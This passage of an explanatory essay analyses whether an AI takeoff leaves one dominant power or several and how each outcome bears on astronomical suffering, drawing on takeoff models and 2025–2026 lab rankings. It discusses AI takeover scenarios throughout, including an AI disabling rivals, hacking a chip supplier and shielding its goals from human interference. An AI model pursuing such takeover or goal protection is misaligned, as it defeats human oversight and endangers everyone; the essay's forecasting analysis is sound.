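# One dominant AI or many: how the outcome of an AI takeoff affects the risk of astronomical suffering

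## What unipolar, multipolar and suffering risk mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to greatly exceed human ability in science, engineering, persuasion, war and most other things that give power. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. After takeoff, one power or several could control the future. In a unipolar outcome, one AI, person, group or state can override every other power. In a multipolar outcome, two or more powers remain that cannot override one another. The polarity of an outcome is whether it is unipolar or multipolar.

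Some unipolar futures and some multipolar ones contain suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Researchers call the danger of such futures suffering risk, or s-risk. It raises the questions of whether takeoff tends to leave one dominant power or several, and how suffering on that scale could come about in each case. The answers are independent, so someone can think a single dominant AI is more likely and still spend all her effort on the multipolar case if she thinks it is much worse.

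### One power or several

The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from the study of international relations. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, scholars in that field call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more than two centres of power. Some writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), call any world with more than one centre multipolar, even if it has only two rival superpowers.

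A wider term for the single-power case is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could block any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine (one far above human ability) that nobody could threaten or thwart. The machine might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving everyone otherwise free. The EA Forum uses a looser definition, under which humanity forms a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Whether a government counts also depends on the size of its domain, so a world government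 would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

In Bostrom's account, these very different arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. His examples are arms races, a scramble for the resources of space, and evolutionary competition that drifts towards a dystopia nobody chose. The large drawback he saw is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad at once. When one state among many goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and its neighbours' success gives reformers a model. A singleton has no neighbours, so these remedies are unavailable, and with good enough surveillance a bad one might last for ever.

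Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He gave no date, and a world republic would fulfil the prediction as well as an AI would, so it is much weaker than the forecast people sometimes take it for, that one AI will win. He argued for it partly by extrapolating the trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states and nation states to today's international bodies, but that trend has so far stopped well short of a world government.

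A technological lead produces a unipolar outcome only if it is large enough, and Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group discussion of his chapter on the subject, participant Joshua Fox condensed the definition to "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Whoever holds this advantage could take complete control but may choose not to.

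It is hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether anyone has such an advantage. Fox suggested that the United States may have had one in the first year of the atomic bomb, when it alone had the weapon and could have struck Soviet cities. Another participant answered that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered after losing much of its territory and army, and most of its factories, in 1941 and 1942. The objection is a good one, because destroying a rival's cities is not the same as ruling the rival. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* makes the same distinction more generally: domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, and may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. What counts as a decisive advantage also depends on the period, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might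 achieve little today.

### Speed and number

Discussions of takeoff often merge three questions: how fast it happens, how many powers exist during it, and how many remain at the end. In the best-known story, a single laboratory's AI improves itself very quickly, nobody else has anything comparable, and that AI takes over. The questions are easy to merge because this story combines a fast takeoff, a single contender throughout, and a single remaining power, but each of these features can occur without the others.

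A slow takeoff can lead to a unipolar outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, described how in a 2019 essay on what he called soft takeoff. In his scenario, many capable AIs already work across the economy, progress is much faster than today but without a sudden jump, and each system has some incentive to behave well. Then one of them buys more computing hardware and puts more effort into improving itself. The improvements help it do more research, which widens its lead until it can defeat all opposition.

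A fast takeoff can still lead to a multipolar outcome. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has sketched a "flash economy", in which a breakthrough lets several systems become superintelligent within months. This is slow enough for the new abilities to spread between systems before any one of them gets too far ahead. Groups of systems then agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors, to avoid fighting over them.

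In Kokotajlo's story, many contenders compete until only one remains. The reverse can also happen. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, but it did not use that position to take control of the world, and then it had a rival. A developer with a clear lead in AI could also hold back because it had moral objections, was cautious, or did not recognise the power it had.

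The speed of a takeoff still affects the number of survivors. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that the leader finishes before anyone else has properly begun. This is a claim about probabilities that evidence could overturn, and it does not follow from the definitions of the terms.

### The counting problem

Counting the powers in a world with AI is unusually difficult because a developer can copy a trained model. Training a leading model costs far more than running another copy of it, so a company that has trained one can run very many copies. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined a world with one to five AI companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest models. He counted "basically 10 minds" that decide almost everything. That world would have millions of agents if every running program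 counted as one, but about ten at most if all programs with the same values counted as one.

Copies of an AI may still fail to act as one, just as people often conflict despite being very similar in design. Developers adapt a model to different customers and tasks by further training, which may change its goals. Even exact duplicates can have opposed interests if each has a goal that refers to itself or its owner. For example, two copies with the goal "keep my employer ahead" would work against each other if their employers were rivals.

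It is also possible to count too many powers, because rivals can bind themselves into one. Bostrom says a singleton could arise from a moral code that spreads because its followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders, until joining is in everyone's interest. If the code is enforceable and demanding enough to coordinate the whole world, its followers form a single agency. The parties to Critch's division of the Earth might also form a singleton, or they might be separate powers observing a truce, depending on whether the agreement can restrain a party that wants to break it.

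Two commenters argued about this under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a chat that Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, held in September 2021. The chat was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas. The commenters address each other as Brian and Daniel, and are almost certainly Brian Tomasik, one of the first people to write about s-risks, and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo put the probability of a unipolar takeoff between 50% and 90%. His estimate included both cases where one AI or "copy-clan" was far enough ahead of the rest and cases where a set of AIs had such similar values and worldviews that he expected no serious failure of cooperation.

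Tomasik would have called that second situation multipolar. He used the word for any world containing agents with appreciably different values, whether or not they come into conflict, and he thought that tiny differences in training data could produce such differences in values. Kokotajlo replied that people care about the distinction because they worry about conflict, so he proposed calling a world multipolar if conflict between its agents is a significant possibility. He then granted that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not on Tomasik's definition, though his picture of the future had not changed. Tomasik pointed out that the number of agents depends on the level of analysis. The United States, for example, is treated as a single actor in world politics but consists of 330 million people who want different things. He also conceded that people are more inclined to speak of many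 entities when conflict is a real possibility, which brought him somewhat closer to Kokotajlo's proposal.

The proposal is attractive to anyone concerned with s-risks, because conflict between AIs is one of the main ways they could come about. But if "multipolar" means that conflict is a real possibility, then a world of several powers securely at peace is unipolar by definition. Under that definition, we can't ask how often multipolar worlds are securely peaceful, which is a large part of what we would want to know.

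Counting powers by who can override whom leaves open how their number affects the risk of astronomical suffering. A million copies of an AI under one effective command count as one power. The parties to a treaty count as one power if their joint enforcement can overcome any member that defects, and as several if a member can walk away. Bostrom counts civilisations that have all come to hold the same values as a singleton, even if none could override another. Under the override test, they are several powers with no reason to fight. Two forecasters who give different odds of a unipolar outcome may therefore disagree only about what "unipolar" means.

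### Suffering risk

S-risks are usually defined as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* takes this definition from a 2016 article by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. "Cosmically significant" means far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Such amounts are conceivable because the future could hold vastly more beings than the present, through the settlement of space or through minds that run on computers. Philosophers dispute whether a digital mind could suffer at all. Someone who is sure that it could not will think s-risks less probable, though not impossible, since biological creatures could spread through space too.

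Researchers sort s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

- In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of some other goal. A civilisation might run enormous computations that involve sentient minds, for instance, without caring what those minds undergo.
- In an agential s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose, out of cruelty or to carry out a threat.
- In a natural s-risk, suffering arises without any agent's intervention and nobody prevents it, as with the suffering of wild animals today.

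The closest precedent for a suffering risk is a case of incidental harm. Industrial technology probably improved the average human life, but it also made factory farming possible. DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion in 2020, up from at least 10 billion a year in 1970. Hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer. The distinction between incidental and agential harm is less clear than it seems, however. An AI that carries out a threat may take no satisfaction in the suffering it causes and care only about its reputation for keeping its word. The harm is still agential because the AI uses the suffering as a means, rather than causing it as a side effect.

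S-risks differ from the risk of human extinction, though people often group them together. Extinction removes all human lives, good and bad, from the future, while an s-risk requires that someone, human or otherwise, exists to suffer. An AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with lifeless machinery would cause extinction but no s-risk. A cruel world government that nobody could overthrow could cause an s-risk while humanity survived. An AI that destroyed humanity and then created suffering minds would cause both. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction.

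The remedies for extinction risks and s-risks also differ. Much work against extinction from AI aims to improve alignment, the degree to which an AI's goals match those its makers intended. DiGiovanni argues that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. It isn't sufficient because a perfectly aligned AI may serve a sadist, and it isn't necessary because even a badly misaligned AI may have no use for minds that suffer.

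Takeoff is a particular worry because its results may be permanent. An AI with settled goals has a strong incentive to keep them, because a successor with other goals would do less to achieve them. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that the first AI able both to beat its competitors and to protect its goals from human interference could put the world into a "persistent state", which lasts for a very long time or forever. His example is unipolar, but a durable settlement among several AIs could fix the future just as firmly, including any suffering the settlement allowed.

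How much weight s-risks deserve depends partly on ethics. Some views put preventing intense suffering before every other goal. Milder views count suffering for more than happiness but allow happiness to outweigh it. Others hold only that creating a miserable life is bad and creating a happy one is at best neutral. People with any of these views have a direct reason to make s-risks a high priority. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering on the same scale, may prefer to work on securing a flourishing future if s-risks are improbable enough. But she still counts vast suffering as a vast loss, and may find that work to prevent it achieves more because so few people have tried.

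Moral uncertainty is another reason to prioritize preventing extreme suffering. Moral views differ widely on what makes a future good but very little on whether extreme suffering makes it bad, so a person unsure which view is right may see preventing it as a relatively safe choice. The main objection is that such a person should first make sure humanity survives, so that it has time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni answers that futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which human values no longer determine what happens, so nobody could act on what further reflection might have taught.

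## The head start of the leading project

In most industries, a lead of a few months is a small advantage that soon disappears. In AI, the same lead could become a large gap in ability if progress speeds up as the technology improves. The leader would still have to use that gap to take control of the world before its rivals copied its advances.

### How six months could be enough

Bostrom's argument depends on what he calls the crossover, the point when an AI takes over from human engineers and the outside world in doing most of the work of improving it. After that, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next, so Bostrom thinks explosive growth is most likely just past the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the speed of takeoff, lists his two later milestones: a single system as capable as all of human civilisation, and then strong superintelligence.

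In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts one year, and the leading project starts six months before the next one. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes at month 12, but the follower, which started at month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. For three months, the leader is superintelligent and the follower has not yet begun its explosive growth. He thinks this would let the leader disable the follower and take permanent control, even though the two takeoffs overlap by half a year.

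The nine months cancel out, because both projects have to go through them. The leader finishes before the follower's crossover whenever its lead is longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence. Varying the figures shows when the result reverses (all numbers are months, and the first row is Bostrom's example):

| Human level to crossover | Crossover to superintelligence | Lead | Leader finishes | Follower reaches crossover |
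|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 90 | 30 | 6 | 120 | 96 |
| 90 | 30 | 36 | 120 | 126 |

With a lead of two months, the follower is past the crossover when the leader finishes. The same happens with the original six-month lead if the slow part of the year comes after the crossover instead of before. A takeoff ten times as long also reverses the result, unless the lead is several years. If leads always lengthened in proportion to takeoffs, the length of a takeoff would not affect the result.

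Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the Cold War, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles, to find out how long leads usually are. The second superpower followed the first by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Five of these leads would be long enough if superintelligence came three months after the crossover, three if it took a year, and none if it took more than five years.

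Finishing first matters only if the gap in ability is large. Bostrom sets an AI's rate of improvement equal to the effort applied to it, divided by how hard it is to improve. If the AI supplies all the effort and the difficulty stays constant, its ability grows exponentially, and it stays ahead of a follower on the same path by a constant ratio. The ratio widens if improvement also gets easier as ability grows. In his example of this case, an AI's ability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, doubles again in the next 7.5 months, and has grown a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover. If two projects followed this curve six months apart, the leader would start about 26% ahead. When the leader reached a thousand times its crossover ability, the follower would have reached less than four times the crossover ability.

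No real system could follow this curve for long, since it goes to infinity at 18 months. Once the leader reaches a physical limit, the follower reaches it six months later and the gap closes. So a lead gives only temporary superiority, which the leader has to use before it ends.

KatjaGrace pointed out that before the crossover, most of the leading project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If rivals can draw on the same outside work, the leader stays six months ahead only by having something they can't get.

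### One project against the whole economy

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether one project could gain a large head start. Yudkowsky thought that one AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world by redesigning itself, since each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He also expected the jump to surprise people. The difference between a dull person and Einstein looks enormous to us, but it is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so an AI that had improved slowly for years might cross that gap in about a month.

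Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that a single project could do this. In his view, progress comes from many innovations across the economy, and firms buy or copy most of what they use. A project that kept its own advances secret would still need everyone else's. His post "Dreams of Autarky" criticises the habit of imagining future technologies as self-sufficient, when real economies depend on trade between specialists.

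Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much of an AI's ability comes from a few general insights, which one laboratory could keep to itself, and how much comes from many separate pieces of knowledge and equipment. Modern language models rely on vast amounts of other people's text and on chips from a worldwide supply chain, which fits Hanson's view better, though Yudkowsky can point out that one general method turned out to work for a very wide range of tasks. Bostrom suggested that an AI might reach human level and then leap ahead by reading everything people had written. That possible cause of a sudden jump has mostly gone, because developers now train their models on much of the internet from the start.

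In the reading group on Bostrom's book, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how large a jump in productivity a project would need to dominate. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant replied that a project does not need to outproduce the world if it can steal from it. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and considered it much more likely that governments would seize a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with seizing theirs.

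He allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. But the change would have to be fast and unexpected, because otherwise other people would have time to invest in AI research themselves. "Short of rapid changes," he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional."

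### A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

Christiano later said he expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project would dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast for the sake of argument and still estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

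Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after the arrival of iron-hulled steamships. He thinks that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world. He concludes that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them at several points in the last 300 years. No country ever got that far ahead. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years.

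He then explains how a project could build up such a lead even though the rest of the world combined innovates faster. In his model, each project decides whether to publish its discoveries or keep them private. Each project can use all the published discoveries plus its own private ones, so the one with the largest private stock is ahead of every other project. Its lead grows if it also adds to its private stock faster than any other project does.

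This works only if the leading project can keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they will still involve ordinary people and institutions. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also doesn't expect the leader to have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors have funded unprofitable AI laboratories for years. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks a single project can keep secrets much more easily than a whole economy.

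In the model, projects can only publish or hoard their discoveries, so two followers never trade private discoveries with each other, which Hanson would expect them to do. Kokotajlo replies that coalitions to share AI research would be hard to organise because the work depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project that might win. That is true, but its members might not stay united after winning.

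His figures are also less favourable than he suggests. In his main scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut this to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, six months equal 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

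The argument also depends on copying speeding up less than invention does. If both became 100 times faster, a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a 100-year lead used to be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect copying to speed up less: people can't think, learn or talk to each other much faster than they do now, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. If the last century's technology had arrived ten times faster and events had kept pace, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. The slow pace of humans would delay anyone trying to copy the leader, but it would also delay the leader if it needed human approval.

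### Estimates of a software intelligence explosion

Kokotajlo took the size of the speed-up from Christiano. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether AI that had automated all of AI research could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, just by finding better algorithms, data and training methods. Better AI does more research, which speeds progress up, but the easy discoveries come first, which slows it down. From past data, Forethought concluded that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In its model, this means that progress accelerates. Months-long training runs and a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the process, but Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both.

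Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They imagined a company that replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stayed fixed. They estimated that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8.

What happens next depends on a parameter called *r*, the number of times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Software counts as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when it has improved in some other way that is equally useful. Each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce. If *r* is above 1, the extra workers more than make up for the growing difficulty of research, and progress accelerates. If *r* equals 1, growth is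 exponential, and if *r* is below 1, progress slows down. In the model,

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)),

where *p* is lower the more that extra researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments. With the median assumptions, *p* is 0.3. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, and about 37% more if *r* is 0.4.

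Their median for *r* is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. They reached the median by starting from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusting it several times:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because better software makes AIs more capable as well as cheaper to run.
- They raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run.
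- They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick up easy discoveries that appear with each new scale of hardware.
- They lowered it again to 1.2 because returns probably get worse as software approaches its limits.

A small change to one of these steps can change the answer. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. With 1.7, the chain would have ended at about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

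They conclude that the explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into one year, with about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Roughly three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, from the first ChatGPT. Such an explosion would be much less extreme than the takeoffs lasting days or weeks that Bostrom found plausible.

The model doesn't include rivals, but its formula can be applied to two identical companies that automate their research six months apart. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days or so. With *r* at 1.2 and the other parameters near their medians, the leader's software doubles about 16 times before the follower starts. With *r* at 0.4, progress slows throughout, but the software still doubles about six times, a 64-fold improvement.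 With *r* at 3.6, the leader reaches the limits of software in under four months. A six-month head start would therefore produce a large software lead across the whole range. Most of that lead would come from the first jump in speed, so whether progress accelerates afterwards matters less than the debate about intelligence explosions might suggest.

The limits of software matter too, because a leader that reaches them can't improve its software further, and the follower can catch up. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after full automation. They call this one of their largest uncertainties, along with the role of computing power. They assume that more thinking can partly substitute for more experiments. If it can't, the first jump and the lead would both be smaller. A follower with many more chips than the leader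 would also have an advantage, because it could run more AI researchers and more experiments.

### From a lead in software to power

Better software does not by itself give anyone control of territory, factories or armies. In the reading group, Joshua Fox gave the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men defeated millions, as an example of a small force with a decisive advantage. Other participants objected that disease had weakened both empires and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo, commenting years later, thought the rebels made the example more relevant, since an AI could also take over by advising one side in a human war. But unlike the Spaniards' allies, a government that had read about AI takeover might foresee what would happen to it.

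Bostrom lists several reasons why human organisations might not use a decisive advantage: they dislike large gambles, conspirators fear that their partners will turn on them, and conquest takes a lot of money and lives. He thinks these reasons would restrain an AI less. It might accept a gamble that no state would, and a unified agent has no partners to fear. A big enough technological lead would also greatly reduce the toll of conquest, for instance by letting the leader disarm other countries without killing anyone.

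A country could gain control without attacking anyone if its economy outgrew all the others combined. Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. With advanced AI, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, so growth could accelerate. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one, until it produced more than 99% of the world's output.

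Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He also notes that a winning coalition might have trouble staying together. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join. A shared ideology or a strong government might prevent such splits.

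The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader's discoveries instead of making their own. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology by selling it. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by having their AIs instruct workers abroad, for example by telling German factory workers how to build new robots. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version of that effort is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips. Davidson thinks it less likely that a single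 company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

In the LessWrong forum comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, two people who are almost certainly Kokotajlo and Davidson argued at length about whether rivals could copy the leader's technology. Kokotajlo objected that engineers who take apart a foreign product work at human speed, however fast its makers are advancing. He added that spying would get harder once AIs had replaced the humans who knew the secrets. Davidson answered that if AI makes designing new technology 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with more clues. It turned out that Davidson assumed both sides had good AI, while Kokotajlo assumed only the leader did.

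They then considered a follower with AI six months behind the leader's. Davidson estimated that, if progress went as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, a six-month lead would be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who were much more capable and thought four times as fast. He agreed that copying might then be too slow to help. But Davidson and Houlden think there is only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's central forecast. Davidson also doubted that followers would have to rely on inferior AI. If several American companies were competing for customers, one would probably sell German firms the AI they needed to copy American products. A company with a monopoly would have good reason to refuse.

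Suppliers could also demand a share of the gains. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, and Davidson suggested that it could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it or hiring away its staff and suppliers. He said that even Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead, but conceded that the United States would catch up quickly if it had over ten times as much computing power.

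By the end, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how fast the leader could build physical industry. Davidson accepted that a leader could outgrow everyone else if it controlled more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of the end of the software explosion. That might require its stock of factories and robots to double in less than three months. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AIs could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. If building the new industry took many years, followers would have AI about as good as the leader's for most of that time.

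## How close the leading developers were in 2025 and 2026

A short takeoff favours whoever is ahead when it begins, so the gap between developers beforehand matters. In 2025 and 2026, the best American companies were usually between a few weeks and a few months apart, and the best Chinese companies were roughly half a year behind them. These figures come from models that developers have made public, in a period when people still directed most AI research.

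### Changes at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models then led the index up to June 2026, each for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

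Seven weeks understates how far ahead a company can get, because Epoch counts models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's o1, which held it for another 98 days, so OpenAI led for more than six months. In 2025, GPT-5 was the top model for only 61 days before OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro passed it. On Epoch's scores, no rival company's model beat GPT-5 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out, 103 days after GPT-5.

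The lag that matters for takeoff is the time a rival needs to reach a level that the leader has already reached. Rivals took almost a year to match GPT-4 and a little over three months to match GPT-5. Some models took the lead by margins too small to be statistically meaningful, and Epoch says that several leads would be moderately longer if it ignored those changes.

By the spring of 2026, several companies were close together. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each released a model between February and April that Epoch scores between 155 and 158, and the margin of error on each score is wider than the differences between them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported a similar cluster on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on a scale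 that works like chess ratings, so voters would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. But voters judge how useful or pleasant a reply is, which may have little to do with how well a model can do AI research.

Meta had joined this group only recently. In April 2025, it released Llama 4 Maverick, which scores about 14 points below the model OpenAI released that month. A year later, its Muse Spark was within three points of the best public model. A separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third in September 2026, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. At the recent pace of progress, a rich company could evidently go from far behind to near the front in about a year.

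### Open models and Chinese models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show roughly where a newcomer could start. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one, compared with three months in its previous analysis. Epoch uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the leader's, the gap is six months.

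The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch thinks its estimate may still be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones.

But an older model can still do much of the same work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

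Both of those models are Chinese, as are most of the leading open-weight models, so the gap between the United States and China is similar. Epoch AI put it at seven months on average from 2023 to late 2025, with a range from 4 to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 vary with the model and the tests:

- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April.
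- DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.
- On Epoch's scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out in April.

In July, after the release of Kimi K3, the German broadcaster DW described China as only a few months behind. China also has several strong developers. The Council on Foreign Relations judged DeepSeek V4 only slightly better than its Chinese competitors. CAISI had already noted a growing number of companies at the Chinese frontier when it tested an earlier Kimi model.

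Which gap matters most for polarity depends on whether governments can override their own companies. If the American and Chinese governments both can, the gaps between American companies matter much less than the gap of about half a year between the two countries. If the companies could defy their governments, there would be perhaps half a dozen contenders, some of them only weeks apart. In either case, the number of AI systems would be a poor guide to the number of powers, because many agents from one developer can act together, as they did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

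### Leads that could grow

The gaps between developers could widen as AI takes over more of the research, because the company with the best models would also have the best automated researchers. In 2023, Anthropic's staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code. By 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI agents could write entire files on their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that code now arrives so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck.

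*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects more evidence of this kind. Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, the company's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

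An OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. These figures mostly measure how much the companies use AI, and higher spending doesn't necessarily lead to better discoveries. Epoch AI (2026), an outside group, found a smaller change in the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

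According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, all the major American laboratories have begun to automate large parts of their research. If they speed up together, none gains much on the others. But a short delay would leave a follower further behind than it does now. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate was that full automation would make software progress eight times faster at first. At that speed, a company that fully automated its research seven weeks before its nearest rival would make more than a year of progress, at recent rates, in those seven weeks.

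Some leads may already be larger than they look, because companies use their best models before releasing them. A model can have large effects without being public. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch doesn't prove that Mythos Preview caused the rise.

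Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending jumped in late July because staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it for more than a month before the public did, which is more than half the time a typical leading model stays at the top of Epoch's index. Other companies hold models back too, so the gap between two developers' internal models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones.

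### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1.

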